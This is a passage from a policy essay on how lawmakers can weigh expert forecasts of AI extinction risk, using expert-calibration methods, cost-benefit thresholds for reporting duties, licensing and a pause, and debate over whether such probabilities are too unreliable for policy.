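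2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.
3. Analysts score how well the ranges fit the answers. With ten questions, an accurate expert should miss about once, and would miss three or more times with a probability of only 7%, or five or more times with a probability of 0.2%. Narrow ranges earn extra credit, but not enough to make up for missing often.
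4. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. The others get weight in proportion to their scores, and analysts take a plain weighted average of their answers to the real questions.

One study asked nine experts about the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Based on their answers to 13 test questions, two of the nine received all the weight in the combined estimate. Across 33 studies with more than 300 experts, only 87 gave ranges that fitted the correct answers acceptably well by the usual statistical standard. When analysts used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, the weighted average outperformed an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies.

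Reputation was a poor substitute for testing, because experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance. Weighting experts by citations could also produce inaccurate averages, which is a reason for caution about giving Hinton extra weight because he is highly cited.

The difficulty with AI risk is finding test questions close enough to the real one, since general knowledge questions won't do. Colson and Cooke's ideal subject is something like how poisonous a new substance is to people, which scientists can't ethically measure but which resembles things they have measured, such as its effects on animals. Nobody has measured anything that closely resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Colson and Cooke also warn that expertise in prediction may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on how people behave, as an AI catastrophe would.

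A committee could still use the method for part of the problem. It could ask each witness for ranges on ten things that will be known within six months, such as the length of task the next leading model can complete, or how many days a company will take to detect its next rogue agent. Scoring the answers would help the committee weight the witnesses' forecasts of AI progress. The scores would be little help in deciding whose extinction estimate to believe, because in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to those estimates.

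### How high a risk justifies a measure

To use a probability, a committee has to know how high it must be before a measure is worth its cost. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C its cost. The measure prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth adopting when

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L).

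Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A duty to report incidents costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Licensing and a pause cost more and do more:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Thinker's weight needed, plain average | Thinker's weight needed, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | a tenth | 1% | none | none |
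| Licensing | 20 | a fifth | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Pause | 100 | half | 20% | 17% | 30% |

The other experts' 5% already justifies the reporting duty, and neither 8.2% nor 13.6% justifies a pause. The thinker's view can therefore change only the licensing decision, and whether it does depends on the averaging rule. Licensing is justified by the plain average of 13.6% but not by the 8.2% from the other rule.

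The correction for overconfidence also affects the result. Without it, the average of log-odds would have been 10.1%, just enough for licensing. If the committee had instead halved the probability itself, as Ngo suggested for Yudkowsky, the averages would have been about 9% and 7%, too low for licensing under either rule. When a decision depends on choices like these, the committee should admit that it is close.

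The same calculation applies to a thinker who considers the risk low. If the thinker had said 0.1% and the committee had used that figure uncorrected, the plain average would have been 4.5% and the log-odds average 3.4%, and no decision would have changed. To persuade the committee against the reporting duty, the thinker's estimate would need 82% of the weight in the plain average or 42% in the log-odds average.

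The thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing. If the committee could adopt only one measure, licensing would be better than the reporting duty only above 19%, because the duty costs so little. If the committee had already adopted the duty, licensing would remove a fifth of the remaining risk, and the threshold for licensing would rise slightly to 11.1%.

### Acting now or waiting

A committee can also wait for better evidence. Suppose it puts the risk at 14%, so licensing would prevent an expected loss of 28 units at a cost of 20, for a net gain of 8. A year of testing has a one in four chance of raising the estimate to 44%, and will otherwise lower it to 4%. If the committee waits and requires licensing only if the estimate rises, it gains 68 units a quarter of the time, or 17 on average. Waiting is therefore worth more than twice as much as acting now, provided the law would work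 just as well a year later.

If a year's delay reduces the law's effect by more than about 41%, acting now is better. Hinton's "maybe a year" matters most here. A senator who asks him about the deadline should ask which measures would stop working after it, and why.

Acting early is safer if the law can be reversed. Suppose only 5 of the 20 units fall in the first year, and Congress repeals the law if the news is good. Acting now is then worth at least 13 units, and waiting is better only if the delay reduces the law's effect by less than about 17%. An expiry date makes repeal more likely because Congress would have to vote to keep the law. Without one, an agency and the companies used to dealing with it may fight to keep the law. A pause may be harder to reverse than it looks, because a country that resumes work can't recover a lead it lost during the pause. Extinction is irreversible, which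 is a reason to act on a lower probability when evidence might come too late.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

All of these calculations need a value for p. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use anyone's estimate. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the figure it relies on, and they see only three ways to do that.

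One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as insurers do when they use past accidents to estimate a driver's risk. Human extinction by AI has no similar cases. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend based on deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people fear.

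Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur. No comparable theory covers technical progress and the behavior of governments. Calculations of the computing power needed to match a brain, such as Cotra's, don't address loss of control.

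That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the chart. The reasons the forecasters wrote down were much like anyone else's speculation.

They argue that track records can't validate these guesses. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring method, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

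Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods have no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor admit there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but find them less persuasive. They set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others.

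Much of this is convincing, especially for small probabilities. Nobody can show that the risk is 1% and not 0.01%, so the case for the reporting duty shouldn't rest on p being just above 1%. The argument about scoring is weaker for larger errors. A forecaster who gives 10% to things that happen 1% of the time will expect about ten events in every 100 cases and see about one, which anyone can notice. Errors this large are the ones that matter for licensing and a pause. A good record on other subjects might still not carry over to extinction, however.

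Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus responds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who has been right about AI progress, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with her about AI progress. They would let policymakers use forecasts of clearly defined milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, and object only to using forecasts of extinction.

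A stronger reply is that a committee can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to name a number. If it accepts the costs and benefits in the example and votes against licensing, it is acting as though the risk were below 10%. Readers of the essay also pointed out that the uncertainty applies to arguments against restrictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

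Another reader found a problem that also affects the threshold formula. Experts who estimate extinction risk usually don't specify what they assume people will do to prevent extinction. If everyone were sure that governments would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would estimate the risk from asteroids at close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, an expert who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction may already be counting on the law that the committee is considering. The committee should ask for two estimates, one with the law and one without it.

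### Measures that work across the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to choose policies that make sense for a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. The example's measures can be tested in this way. The table gives each one's expected benefit minus its cost, in units, at four estimates from the real debate:

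| Estimate of the risk | Reporting duty | Licensing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022) | −0.6 | −19 | −98 |
| 5% (median AI researcher in 2023) | 4 | −10 | −75 |
| 25% (median AI safety leader in 2026) | 24 | 30 | 25 |
| 50% (Hinton, by some accounts) | 49 | 80 | 150 |

The reporting duty is the safest choice. It loses almost nothing at the lowest estimate, and if the reports also helped prevent at least one unit of harm from ordinary cyberattacks, its benefits would at least match its burdens even if there were no risk of extinction. A committee could adopt it without deciding whether Hinton or the superforecasters were right.

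But a measure that does well at every risk estimate can still do far too little at the high ones. If the risk is 50%, the reporting duty leaves nine-tenths of it in place, and a committee that adopted nothing else would end up 101 units worse off than with a pause. One compromise is to adopt the reporting duty now, prepare stronger measures, and agree in advance what evidence would bring them into force. Incident reports would supply some of that evidence.

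### When the loss swamps everything else

In the example, a pause cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe. With more realistic figures, even a very small probability can justify a very expensive policy. Suppose a committee values each life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do. The lives of 340 million Americans are then worth $3.4 quadrillion. A pause that cost $1 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.06%, which is lower than even the superforecasters' estimate. If the committee also counts everyone who might ever be born, the threshold falls almost to zero.

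Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Such arguments can be used to support too many conclusions. Someone could say that a pause has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, perhaps by letting a more reckless country build superintelligence first, and the same enormous loss would then count against the pause.

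A committee should still take large losses into account. A 5% chance of everyone dying is too high to be a Pascal's wager, and people buy insurance against much less likely disasters. But when L is huge, the decision depends heavily on r, the share of the risk that the measure would remove. If other countries carried on and the American pause removed only a thousandth of the risk, its threshold would rise from 0.06% to 29%. Diplomats and people who have enforced treaties know more than Hinton or LeCun about whether other countries would carry on. A committee may therefore be making a mistake if it spends all its time asking famous witnesses about the probability of extinction.

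### How much risk the public should accept

Even perfect knowledge of p and r wouldn't settle the decision, because C and L depend on what people value. Two citizens who agree that the risk is 5% may disagree about how much growth or how many new medicines they would give up to reduce it, and an expert on neural networks has no more right than anyone else to answer for them. Zagzebski writes that authority about what is true can't, by its nature, be democratic. Lawmaking authority should be democratic, so even if a committee let a scientist's view replace its own on the facts, it would still have to make the value judgements itself.

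Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, particularly when the limits burden some people more than others. Restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download, for example, would burden the people and companies who benefit from those models. A government could hardly justify the restriction to them by citing a famous scientist's 99% certainty.

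This is a good reason to demand an explanation that the public can follow, which is also what Lackey wants from an adviser. It isn't a decisive reason to leave AI companies alone. If the danger is real, the companies are imposing it on people who never agreed to it. Reasonable people can reject the belief that the danger is small enough to ignore, just as they can reject the belief that it isn't, so a legislature can't use the principle to decide which belief to act on.

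Legislators can reduce the influence of any one witness by settling the value questions before the hearing. A committee could publish how large a risk it thinks the public would accept, how much it would spend to reduce that risk, and who should bear the cost. It could then ask the experts only how likely the harm is and what each measure would achieve. Voters who disliked the result could see whether they disagreed with the experts about the danger or with their representatives about what to do.
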